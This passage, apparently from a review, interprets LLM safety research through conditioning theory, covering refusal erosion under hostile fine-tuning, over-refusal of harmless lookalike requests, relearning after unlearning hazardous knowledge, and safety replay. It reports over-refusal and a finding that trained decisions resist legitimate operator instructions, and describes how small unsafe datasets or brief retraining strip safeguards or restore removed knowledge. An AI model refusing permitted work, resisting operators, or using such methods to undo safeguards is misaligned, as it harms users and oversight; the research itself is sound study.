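Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining behaviour is entrenched and that models tend to return to it, a property they call elasticity. This is nearly the opposite of the idea that extra safety training entrenches refusals, in which case hostile data should take longer to remove them.

The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, because a compression program can give short codes to words to which the model assigns high probability. A word with a probability of 1/8 needs three bits. The total code length is the total cross-entropy loss expressed in bits, so fitting several datasets means compressing them together with limited capacity.

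Ji and colleagues then work out the effect of adding a little new data to a large pretraining set and a small safety set. If the pretraining set is *k* times as large as the safety set, the model's fit to the safety examples changes about *k* times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The proof assumes that probabilities across possible replies follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, an assumption they name as the theory's main limitation.

 

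A bigger difficulty is that the theorem describes a model that learns all the data together, whereas fine-tuning trains the model only on the newest data. If 10,000 safety examples were mixed with 100 hostile ones, the safety examples would outweigh them. But when the hostile examples come last, the Rescorla-Wagner rule already predicts that a few of them can undo a large safety set, even without any pull from pretraining.

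The experiments are harder to explain with the rule. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive data started with better scores, but their scores declined faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed for all the models.

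The rule predicts that a stronger refusal will fall faster, because it produces a larger error. It does not predict that the refusal will end up weaker than one that started lower. If one number describes a refusal, two models that reach the same strength must behave identically from then on, so their curves can meet but never cross. This holds for both squared error and the cross-entropy logit, so neither explains the crossing. The crossing resembles the puzzling finding in rats that extra training can make a response disappear sooner. The rule could produce a crossing only if the additional examples had moved strength onto features that the hostile data shared more fully. That is possible here, since Ji and colleagues varied the number of distinct examples and not the number of repetitions.

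Reversing the order, with negative reviews first, and using DPO for the second stage both gave the same pattern. The effect therefore isn't limited to safety or to one training method.

The effect also grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same trend with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a stronger pull towards pretraining, but larger models may instead learn more from each example, including the hostile ones.

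In a separate test, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' replies (forwards) and later versions on earlier versions' replies (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. Under the squared-error rule, moving between two strengths involves the same error in either direction. Cross-entropy is not symmetric in this way, and the earlier versions' replies may also have been easier to predict, so the lower loss is weak evidence that the model was pulled back towards its earlier behaviour.

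Resistance to instructions differs from resistance to training. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that some trained decisions resist instructions from a legitimate operator, such as a company deploying the model, even though fine-tuning can easily damage safety behaviour in general. Fine-tuning with LoRA sometimes increased this resistance. In the rule's terms, an instruction is one more cue in the sum, and a strong enough response will outweigh it. The same response could still be easy to retrain, because training, unlike an instruction, changes the weights.

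### Longer pretraining

Pretraining allows tests of much larger amounts of training than safety training does. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Jacob Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights. (Jacob Springer is not the Springer who led the work on curvature.) After the same instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a tuned checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. An OLMo model with seven billion weights showed no such loss at up to 3 trillion tokens.

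The experiment shows that a longer-trained ability can be easier to damage, which neither the squared-error rule nor the logit calculation predicts. The untuned model was still improving at 3 trillion tokens, so the experiment did not test training past the plateau. It also did not measure refusals.

To find out why, Jacob Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, general language ability still eventually declined with longer pretraining on four of six tasks.

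Their mathematical explanation uses a network with two linear layers, trained on squared error. The network learns features one at a time, strongest first, and learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ². But the layers multiply each other, so the weights in one layer amplify any noise in the other. With *d* inputs and noise of variance γ² in every weight, each learned feature adds 2*d*γ²σ to the expected error. Suppose 2*d*γ² is 0.2. Learning a feature of strength 1 removes an error of 1 and adds 0.2, which is a net improvement. Learning a feature of strength 0.1 removes only 0.01 and adds 0.02, so it makes the noisy network worse.

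In a one-layer network, the same noise would add the same error no matter how much the network had learned. The fragility therefore comes from depth, and it would appear even without cross-entropy.

The learning rate may be part of the cause, along with the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that this decay makes models fragile. The argument starts from the delta rule's limit on step size, which requires the learning rate times the largest curvature of the loss to stay below 2. In the delta rule, the inputs fix that curvature. In a deep network it depends on the weights, and training tends to increase it until it reaches the limit. A lower learning rate allows more curvature, so the weights can settle where the loss curves more sharply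 and a given change to them does more harm.

SmolLM3-3B was a useful test case for Rofin and colleagues because its developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. The model's sensitivity to noise and the amount it forgot in fine-tuning both stayed flat until the decay began, then rose sharply. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation. Jacob Springer and colleagues' small models are evidence against decay being the only cause, since all of them finished at a learning rate of zero and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. But a longer run also makes more updates at low learning rates, so it is hard to separate the effect of decay from the effect of training length.

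Developers can also put safety material into pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material from the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. This material included refusals and harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger. Until it was introduced, the models saw only safe text. Starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models straight after pretraining, although starting at 0% supplied the most safety material. After further training on maths, the models that started at 0% or 20% held up best under ordinary sampling. More safety material did not reliably make the models safer, but the amount and the timing changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

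### Over-refusal

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* illustrates over-refusal with "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that contains the word "kill" and the phrase "how to kill a python".

Over-refusal rates vary widely. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and found refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Models that process speech can have higher rates. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which uses audio requests, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of the harmless ones and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%.

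Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of answering harmful ones (−0.032). If over-refusal came only from refusals being too strong, the models that refused the most harmless requests should have answered the fewest harmful ones. The models must therefore differ largely in how well they separate the two kinds of request, which depends on which cues the refusal strength is attached to.

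The Rescorla-Wagner rule illustrates this in the earlier worked example, where requests share a chat format *s* and harmful ones have a feature *h*. Suppose a harmless lookalike has *h* at 0.8 of full strength, plus an innocent feature of its own. After training on harmful requests alone, the model refuses a new lookalike with strength 0.9. Adding 100 ordinary benign requests with answers lowers this only to 0.80, because they teach the model about *s* but not *h*.

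Lookalikes with answers work better, but only when there are many different ones. A single example lowers refusal of a *new* lookalike only to 0.88, because most of the correction goes to that example's own innocent feature. With 100 different examples, refusal of a new lookalike falls to 0.30. This requires large opposing weights, 3.5 on *h* and −2.5 on *s*, which the rule reaches slowly because the requests it must separate are so similar. Repetition therefore matters here under the squared-error rule too, long after the model has learned to refuse obvious harm.

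The large weights have a drawback, because a truly harmful request whose wording shows *h* at only 0.8 now gets a refusal strength of 0.30 as well. This may explain a result in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which followed refusal training for up to 12 passes. Additional passes could reduce over-refusal while increasing harmful compliance, though not steadily from one pass to the next. The over-refusal scores were also noisy, differing by up to 8 percentage points between random seeds. These results don't show how long the refusals would have lasted under later fine-tuning.

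Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for shared features inside Llama-2-7B-Chat by comparing gradients, the directions in which different examples push the weights. Harmful requests paired with refusals all had similar gradients. These were closer to the gradient for refusing a lookalike than to the gradient for answering it. By the one-step equation for deep networks, training the model to refuse a harmful request therefore tends to make it more likely to refuse lookalikes too. The gradients for ordinary benign requests overlapped much less with those for harmful requests.

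Some of that overlap probably comes from the replies. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so training on any refusal strengthens the same words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) supports this. Models trained only on the reasons for declining, without a statement of refusal, wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on the statements. The difference held for safety sets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples.

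Chen and colleagues also found that harmful requests and lookalikes were distinct in the network's middle layers but overlapped in later ones. They suggest that the overlap makes the boundary harder to maintain. The overlap could equally be a result of over-refusal, since late layers prepare the next word, which is the same for both requests if the model is about to refuse them.

They then trained three older models on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless lookalikes. Their method, GOAL, removes the part of each lookalike's update that lies along the main refusal directions. It also adds a term that pushes the two kinds of request apart inside the network. The table shows the share of harmless lookalikes in OR-Bench's hard set that each model answered.

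| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 70.1% |

Safety scores hardly changed in the Llama models and rose in Gemma. For Llama, including lookalikes accounted for most of the improvement, as the rule predicts, and the improvement carried over to two test sets that had supplied no training examples. Gemma's small decline under ordinary fine-tuning doesn't fit the rule. GOAL's advantage is consistent with it, because in the worked example, removing the refusal direction from a lookalike's update leaves almost all of the correction on its innocent feature, so learning the exception barely affects refusal of real harm.

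Training on more safety material does not necessarily increase over-refusal. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the models trained on it from the earliest point, and therefore on the most of it, were the most likely to answer ordinary requests. Much of that material explained dangerous subjects instead of only showing refusals to discuss them, which may have helped the models distinguish discussion from misuse.

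Shared features can't explain every case of over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes one line of work that attributes over-refusal to models' attention to particular harmful words, which is a simple version of the Rescorla-Wagner account, and another that attributes it to ambiguity in the requests. If a nurse and a poisoner asked about a lethal dose in exactly the same words, no amount of training on the words alone could teach a model to answer one and refuse the other.

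## Experiments on relearning after machine unlearning

When a nurse and a poisoner could ask a question in the same words, a developer may prefer a model that does not know the answer. Machine unlearning is meant to produce such a model. The developer chooses a forget set, the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the material it should keep. Ideally, the model ends up as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

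Machine unlearning experiments also test the Rescorla-Wagner rule's prediction that extinction erases what was learned, so that relearning takes as long as the first learning did. These experiments remove knowledge deliberately, whereas the refusals that Guo and colleagues restored with ten safety examples had been lost unintentionally. If knowledge comes back quickly even after deliberate removal, accidental loss is unlikely to erase much.

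### Training without a stopping point

In an extinction trial, the outcome is missing, so the target λ is 0 and learning stops when the associative strength reaches 0. A language model has no exact counterpart to this target because it always has to predict some next token, so developers have tried several substitutes.

The simplest is gradient ascent, which takes an ordinary training step on the forget set and reverses its sign. For a single cue under squared error, with the original target at 1, the update becomes:

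ΔV = −η (1 − V)

The error now grows with every step. At a rate of 0.1 and a starting strength of 0.99, the strength reaches 0 after about 48 steps. After 96 steps it is below −90, and it keeps falling as long as training continues.

Cross-entropy loss changes the timing, so that overlearning protects well against gradient ascent. In the earlier calculation for a single logit *z*, each unit of training raised *z* + eᶻ by 1. Each unit of gradient ascent lowers this sum by 1, exactly reversing the original training. If an answer took 1,000 units to train, gradient ascent takes another 1,000 to bring its probability back to 50%, whereas training on the opposite answer would take about 8.

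But gradient ascent doesn't stop at 50% either. Ten units later the logit is at about −9, and it would take ten units of retraining just to bring it back to 0, where a model that had never learned the answer would start. If only this logit mattered, relearning after gradient ascent would be slower than learning the first time.

Because gradient ascent keeps raising the loss without limit, it also damages everything else that uses the same weights. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to a small Llama model that had learned facts about invented authors. When they asked what one author's parents did for a living, the model repeated "always" over and over. Many versions of gradient ascent therefore add a second term to the loss, either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set.

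Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. Let *r* be the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent push by:

2*r*ᵝ / (1 + *r*ᵝ)

Here β is a setting of the method, not the β of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. With β at 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and drops to 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability, and to 0.02 when it has a hundredth. This is closer to extinction, because learning slows as the response disappears, but the loss reaches its minimum only at a probability of zero.

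Other methods train the model on new responses. One uses random answers, and another, WHP (short for *Who's Harry Potter?*, the paper that introduced it), uses generic continuations. In both methods, the error shrinks as the model approaches its target, and the training resembles pairing an old cue with a new outcome more than it resembles extinction.

Another group of methods changes the model's internal representations. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the internal activity that dangerous text produces towards a random target and limits the change for other text. The error can also reach zero here, but by then the method has scrambled the model's processing of the subject rather than just weakened one answer.

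### Paraphrases that survive

Experiments on relearning should first check that unlearning removed the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives another example, in which the model had learned the sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap with the original fell from 1.00 to 0.20. By both measures the unlearning had worked, but the model still answered "She mainly writes in English" when asked which language the author writes in.

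The proposed explanation is Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, in which penalising one answer shifts probability to the most likely alternatives. For a well-learned sentence, these tend to be paraphrases of it. The suggested remedy is to penalise the model's most confident alternatives along with the original answer. One version penalises likely tokens, and another samples whole replies from the model and adds them to the forget set.

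In Rescorla-Wagner terms, lowering the probability of a sentence extinguishes only that sentence, and the model may still be able to state the fact in other words. If so, a later "recovery" of the original wording would be unsurprising and would not count as savings.

### Losses that retraining reverses

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested what happens when unlearning seems to have destroyed nearly everything. They made Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, forget scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests, then briefly retrained it on the same material. The table shows the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates. "Drift" measures how far the model's internal activity had moved from that of the original model.

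| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy: unlearned → retrained | Maths problems: unlearned → retrained | Drift: unlearned → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 39.6% | 0 |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 12.3% → 39.9% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 0.0% → 39.9% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

The maths column is the most informative because the retraining data consisted of abstracts and code. At the middle learning rate, the model went from solving no problems to solving as many as it had before unlearning. Brief retraining on that data can hardly have taught it to solve word problems from scratch, so the ability must have stayed in the weights. This strongly contradicts the prediction that nothing remains of a learned response once it falls to zero.

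At the highest learning rate, almost none of the unlearned material came back. Xu and colleagues sort unlearning into four kinds, according to whether retraining reverses it and whether it damages other abilities. Irreversible unlearning that destroys the whole model is useless. Developers want an irreversible loss of the forget set alone, which proved the hardest kind to produce.

To measure drift, Xu and colleagues find the two directions in each layer along which the original model's activity varies most. They measure how far the average activity has moved in the plane of those directions, then average over layers. They also use three other measures, the first of which compares the single main direction in the original and altered models. The second, centred kernel alignment, checks whether inputs that produced similar activity still do, with 1 meaning an unchanged pattern. The third,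 Fisher information, measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. When unlearning was reversible, all of these measures largely returned to their original values after retraining.

Drift before retraining predicted whether retraining would restore accuracy, which could not be predicted from a score of 0%. But there is no universal threshold, and Xu and colleagues accept that the boundary depends on the method and the task. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with a drift of 2.56 after gradient ascent recovered to 77.2% accuracy, while one with a drift of 1.26 after NPO recovered to 43.6%.

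The paper's best candidate for a targeted, irreversible loss came from a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. However, accuracy on the retain set also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The paper describes the loss as "seemingly irreversible", which is about right because the retraining left out the forget set, and in the main experiments a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance.

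Recovery also depended on the text used for further training. After gradient ascent had reduced a model's accuracy to 0%, training on a tenth of the forget set restored it to 67.3%. The same amount of retained or unrelated text restored practically nothing. With ten times as much, retained text brought accuracy to 75.9% and unrelated text to 65.7%. Some of this recovery is probably general fluency, because a model that can predict ordinary text again will do better on any abstract, including those it was never trained on.

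A few retrained models scored higher than the original on the forget set, reaching up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had sharpened the model's representations. A simpler possibility is that retraining gave the models extra training on the tested material. Giving the original model the same extra training would show which explanation is right.

Only retraining brought the knowledge back. Rewording the questions, adding a jailbreak prompt, showing five examples from the forget set and rounding the weights to four bits all left accuracy at essentially 0%. A rat's extinguished fear can return when someone moves the rat to another box, but no change of context restored this model's knowledge.

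### Neurons that suppress an answer

Unlearned knowledge could return quickly for several reasons. The knowledge might be intact, with something else in the network suppressing it. Unlearning might have moved the weights so little that further training easily moves them back. Or the model might use related facts it still has to relearn the missing ones.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tested whether unlearning suppresses facts instead of erasing them. They multiplied each neuron's activity by the slope of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activity. The result is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if the neuron works against it. If unlearning erased a fact, the supporting influence should shrink. In most of the methods they tested, which included gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, the opposing influence grew more than the supporting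 influence shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

These neurons look much like conditioned inhibitors. In the earlier example of the dog, extinction in a new room left the bell at 0.5 and the room at −0.5. The delta rule divides the change among all the features active at the time, so it produces a suppressor whenever other features are active alongside the one supporting the response, as is always the case in a network with thousands of active neurons.

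The comparison also suggests why a new prompt doesn't bring back the knowledge. The dog's inhibitor is the room, so the inhibition ends when the dog leaves. If the question itself activates the suppressing neurons, they will be active in every context where someone asks it. Only changing the weights, or intervening on the neurons directly, would then remove the suppression.

Gradient ascent should also make inhibitors stronger than extinction does, because it continues past zero. Yang and colleagues found signs of this. They converted the activity in each layer into a choice between the correct answer and a random wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5 accuracy. After gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, accuracy in layers 18 to 27 was about 0.2. A model that reliably ranks the right answer below a wrong one still has information about which answer is right. Testing only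 questions the model got wrong would also push accuracy below 0.5, but a model trained with Yang and colleagues' own method stayed near 0.5 on the same test.

They then measured recovery in two ways, using three-option multiple-choice questions about celebrities. First, they retrained Llama-3.2-3B on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 0% to 68.4% when the facts had been unlearned with gradient ascent and to 52.6% with RMU, but only to 18.3% with NPO. Hinton and Plaut's small network recovered unpractised pairs in much the same way.

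Second, Yang and colleagues retrained the models on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that an inhibitor fades when it appears alone, so if ordinary requests activate the suppressing neurons, benign fine-tuning should weaken them and the facts should return. Yang and colleagues report that the facts did return, but the Llama models scored 13.3% to 33.3%, no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three options. The test included only questions the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so the score started at 0% and any reshuffling of guesses would have raised it. The Qwen model unlearned by gradient ascent did recover clearly, to 63.6%.

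The proposed remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty for any growth in opposing influence. For the dog, this would be like holding the room at 0, which forces the bell to lose all its strength. With SSIUU, Llama scored 14.8% on the remaining forgotten celebrity facts after retraining on a tenth of them. On facts about invented authors, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer, retraining still raised the score from 17.8 to 31.8. With gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, the score rose from 19.3 to 45.4.

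In *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to make models less likely to answer harmful prompts, then counted replies containing refusal words. Unlearning by gradient ascent raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-3B from 62.9% to 79.6%, and retraining lowered it to 57.7%. They call this retraining benign, but it used part of the forget set, text describing subjects taken from harmful requests.

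The original model fell from 62.9% to 54.8% after the same retraining, so part of the drop had nothing to do with unlearning. But the advantage from gradient ascent also shrank from 16.7 percentage points to 2.9, so retraining undid most of what unlearning had achieved.

Their own method almost freezes any weight that did not already support the harmful answer, so that it cannot become a suppressor. It also protects weights that matter for general ability. After retraining, the model's refusal rate fell only from 91.0% to 88.6%. Without the rule against new suppressors, the rate fell from 90.5% to 81.2%, which supports their account. However, a version that restricted weights at random also saw only a small drop, from 82.1% to 79.6%. With a rival method that avoids disturbing representations shared by harmful and harmless text, the rate fell by just one point, from 90.5%. Blocking suppressors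 helps, but it does not seem to be the only way to make unlearning last.

### Back along the same path

Nobody can read a language model's weights and see whether they contain a fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to read this way. Each network had a row of on-off inputs and learned to answer yes if all the inputs in at least one of several groups, called clauses, were on. The first layer's weights show which clauses the network has learned.

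They erased one clause, using settings chosen to leave the others working. Then they counted how many more training passes the network needed to recognise the erased clause at least 80% of the time.

Two of the methods, gradient ascent and task-vector erasure, changed the trained network directly. Task-vector erasure trained a copy of the network further on the target clause, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original's weights. In the third method, a new network learned to imitate the old one without any examples of the target clause.

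| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 passes | 37 passes; 54% had not recovered by 60 |
| Task vector | 10 passes | 14 passes; 17% had not recovered by 60 |
| New network | 17 passes | None had recovered by 60 |

Training on the other clauses often restored the erased one, even when the clauses had no inputs in common. The first two methods had barely changed the direction of the weights, by at most 0.017 on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

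Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the recovery. Random drift in the weights might be enough to undo such a slight change, or training on the other clauses might push shared features back towards their old values. To distinguish between them, they measured how much of the weight change during recovery lay along the line that the weights had followed during erasure. After task-vector erasure, the average shares were between 0.91 and 1.00. Random drift would give about 0.42 for a clause of four inputs. They conclude that the network tends to restore its original weights.

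The result is stronger evidence against random drift than for a memory of the old weights. The share doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement, though the clause's return suggests the weights moved backwards. A more serious problem is that the inputs in a clause all play the same part, so almost any training would tend to change their weights by similar amounts. Erasure and recovery could then follow the same line simply because training moves the weights along few others. Weights in clauses that nobody had tried to erase showed nearly the same alignment, which fits this explanation.

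The new network is the closest these studies come to a learner that never saw the target. It needed 17 passes to learn the clause, while the network erased by gradient ascent needed only 7, so the erased network showed large savings. But the new network also failed to learn the clause within 60 passes when the training data contained every clause, including the target. It may have settled into a solution that made further learning difficult. If so, part of its slowness is weak evidence that the erased network kept a memory of the clause.

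The evidence on whether unlearning makes only small, easily reversed changes to language models is mixed. Xu and colleagues rounded every weight in a model to four bits, a small and arbitrary disturbance, and this restored none of the forgotten material. However, they cite other work in which rounding did restore forgotten material.

### Help from related knowledge

A model that has lost one fact about Harry Potter may still know many others, and these might help it recover the missing one. Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied such connections between facts in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*. They built a map of which characters appear together in the Harry Potter books and another of which people and things appear together in Wikipedia articles on US senators. They scored each question by how closely the names in it were linked to central figures on the corresponding map.

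Before unlearning, the four models tested recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty to protect other text, they turned negative, from −0.14 to −0.25, so well-connected facts had become slightly less likely to be recalled.

The delta rule's account of shared features would suggest this reversal. Training on one fact in the forget set also slightly changes the model's response to other facts that share its weights, and these changes add up for a fact that shares weights with many others. Under gradient ascent the changes never shrink, whereas WHP trains towards a new reply, so its changes shrink once the model has learned that reply. Shah and colleagues similarly conclude that WHP suppresses the model's answers, while gradient ascent disrupts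 the pathways behind them. Shared weights should also help recovery, since retraining on one fact would also correct the others that share its weights.

The effect is small, because a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to name more, or fewer, connected people. Naming more people raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. They regard this as evidence of cause and effect, but an extra name can also be a clue to the answer. Also, before the rewriting, the gradient-ascent models recalled 37% of the well-connected questions and 13% of the others, which is the reverse of the correlation they report.

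### Slower recovery

The most recent method slows recovery without preventing it. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security while leaving other abilities alone. Their method, LOCUS, has three stages:

1. It pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps internal activity between the two. The parts of the network where a swap changes the answer most are the ones to edit.
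2. Within those parts, it finds the few directions in which the paired questions differ. It removes these directions from the weights, except where they overlap with directions that ordinary tasks use.
3. It applies a forgetting update to about 1% of the weights in the chosen parts, after subtracting the component that would most affect ordinary tasks.

In Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on the hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general ability. Gradient ascent on all the weights lowered accuracy to a similar 39.8%, but the model kept only 87.4% of its general ability.

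Das and Roy then retrained the models on 100 examples from the hazardous biology domain, where accuracy before unlearning was 64.8%. After 25 steps, the gradient-ascent model rose from 38.9% to 61.0%, recovering 85% of the accuracy it had lost. The LOCUS model rose from 37.8% to 44.5%, recovering 25%. After 100 steps, the gradient-ascent model reached 64.5% and the LOCUS model reached 58.4%. Two smaller models showed the same pattern. Das and Roy say that their results do not establish that the knowledge was deleted.

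They also trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers from the model's internal activity. Accuracy was above 76% in the late layers of the original model, and still about 67% in the middle layers after gradient ascent. After LOCUS, it fell to about 31.5% in the edited layers, close to the 25% expected from guessing. By this test, LOCUS had removed most of the knowledge, yet 100 steps of retraining restored three quarters of the lost performance. The knowledge might have survived in a form that a simple classifier can't detect, or in layers that LOCUS barely changed. Or the model might have relearned it from the retraining examples, helped by the ordinary biology it had retained.

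### Controls that would separate the explanations

Experiments on animals can compare relearning in a trained animal with learning in a new one. Experiments on language models need an equivalent comparison, and they can add tests that are impossible with a rat. The table lists the results we would expect under each explanation of fast return.

| Test | Suppressors hide intact knowledge | Unlearning barely moved the weights | The model relearns from related facts |
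|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the suppressing neurons without retraining | Knowledge returns | Little change | Little change |
| Retrain on some forgotten facts, then test others that cannot be inferred from them | Others return | Others return | Others stay lost |
| Give the same retraining to a model that never saw the facts | It learns more slowly | It learns more slowly | It learns about as fast |

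Jain and colleagues came close to the first test when they restored a small network's lost ability by deleting a few neurons. Their plot-twist experiment was a version of the third test and showed strong savings, but it used ordinary fine-tuning rather than a method designed to make a model forget.

In the third test, the two models should start with the same score and the same general ability, since a model that can only repeat one word after gradient ascent will improve quickly once it can write sentences again. The model that never saw the facts should otherwise have had the same training. Both should also be tested on questions that the retraining data do not answer.

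This control is easy to run when the facts to be unlearned are about invented authors. Researchers have to teach the model these facts first, so they can keep a copy from before that training and give it the same retraining as the unlearned model. Yang and colleagues' results for such authors compare unlearning methods with one another, so they show which method best resists retraining but not how much of the recovery is savings. The control is harder to run for hazardous biology, because the model learned it during pretraining and the control would require a second model pretrained without it.

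## Trials of ways to make safety training last

Conditioning theory suggests five ways to preserve a model's refusals: mixing safety examples into later training, contrasting harmful requests with similar harmless ones, varying the context, starting safety training early, and giving short refreshers afterwards.

A neuroscientist who has spent 20 years training rats and mice drew on that experience to write an essay for AI developers, which gives a similar list. The list starts with early training, because young animals learn arbitrary tasks faster and more reliably than adults. It also recommends training in many settings, teaching a different response to whatever most resembles each cue, and continuing to reward good behaviour in everyday life. In the first version, the author assumed that chatbots keep changing their weights in response to individual users, but corrected this after readers'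 comments and moved the ideas that depended on it to the end of the list.

The essay's advice applies most directly to reinforcement learning, because it is about rewards for actions, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule is about cues that predict outcomes. For example, the essay advises trainers to teach the lookalike before the main response is overlearned, because otherwise the animal never gives them a different response to reward. A model that always refuses lookalikes would likewise give them nothing else to reward. The essay contains no experiments on AI models, so its proposals need support from elsewhere.

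### Mixing safety examples into later training

Researchers call this measure replay. Suppose one example in eleven is a harmful request paired with a refusal, and the rest are new benign requests. In the insurance example, at a learning rate of 0.1, refusal falls from 1 to about 0.63 after 26 examples, because the weight on the chat format drops faster than the refusal examples can offset. Refusal then recovers to about 0.96 after 300 examples, when almost all the strength is on the harmful content, where benign training can't reduce it. Under the rule, a larger share of replayed examples makes the dip shallower and shorter.

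In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested replay on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on three tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. For each task, they added the same 500 safety examples to 5,000 task examples. The safety examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, with answers.

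The trials used the safety examples in two ways. Supervised replay trains the model to reproduce a written reply. Distillation trains it to match the scores the original model gave each possible next token, which pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: lookalikes refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: lookalikes refused |
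|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Both kinds of replay prevented the loss of safety, and the models learned their tasks about as well as they did without replay. The drawback was over-refusal, with supervised replay making Mistral refuse five times as many lookalikes as before. On XSTest, another set of harmless lookalikes, supervised replay raised Llama's refusals from 4.8% to 24.9%, while distillation left them at 4.5%.

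The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains why distillation and supervised replay differ. In distillation, the error starts at zero and grows only if the model drifts. In supervised replay, the written refusals differ from the model's own, so there is an error from the start and the replay also acts as new safety training. The examples may also have taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their style, because the harmful requests were plainly worded and the harmless ones imitated the style of attempts to trick a model. A model that learned this would refuse plainly worded harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

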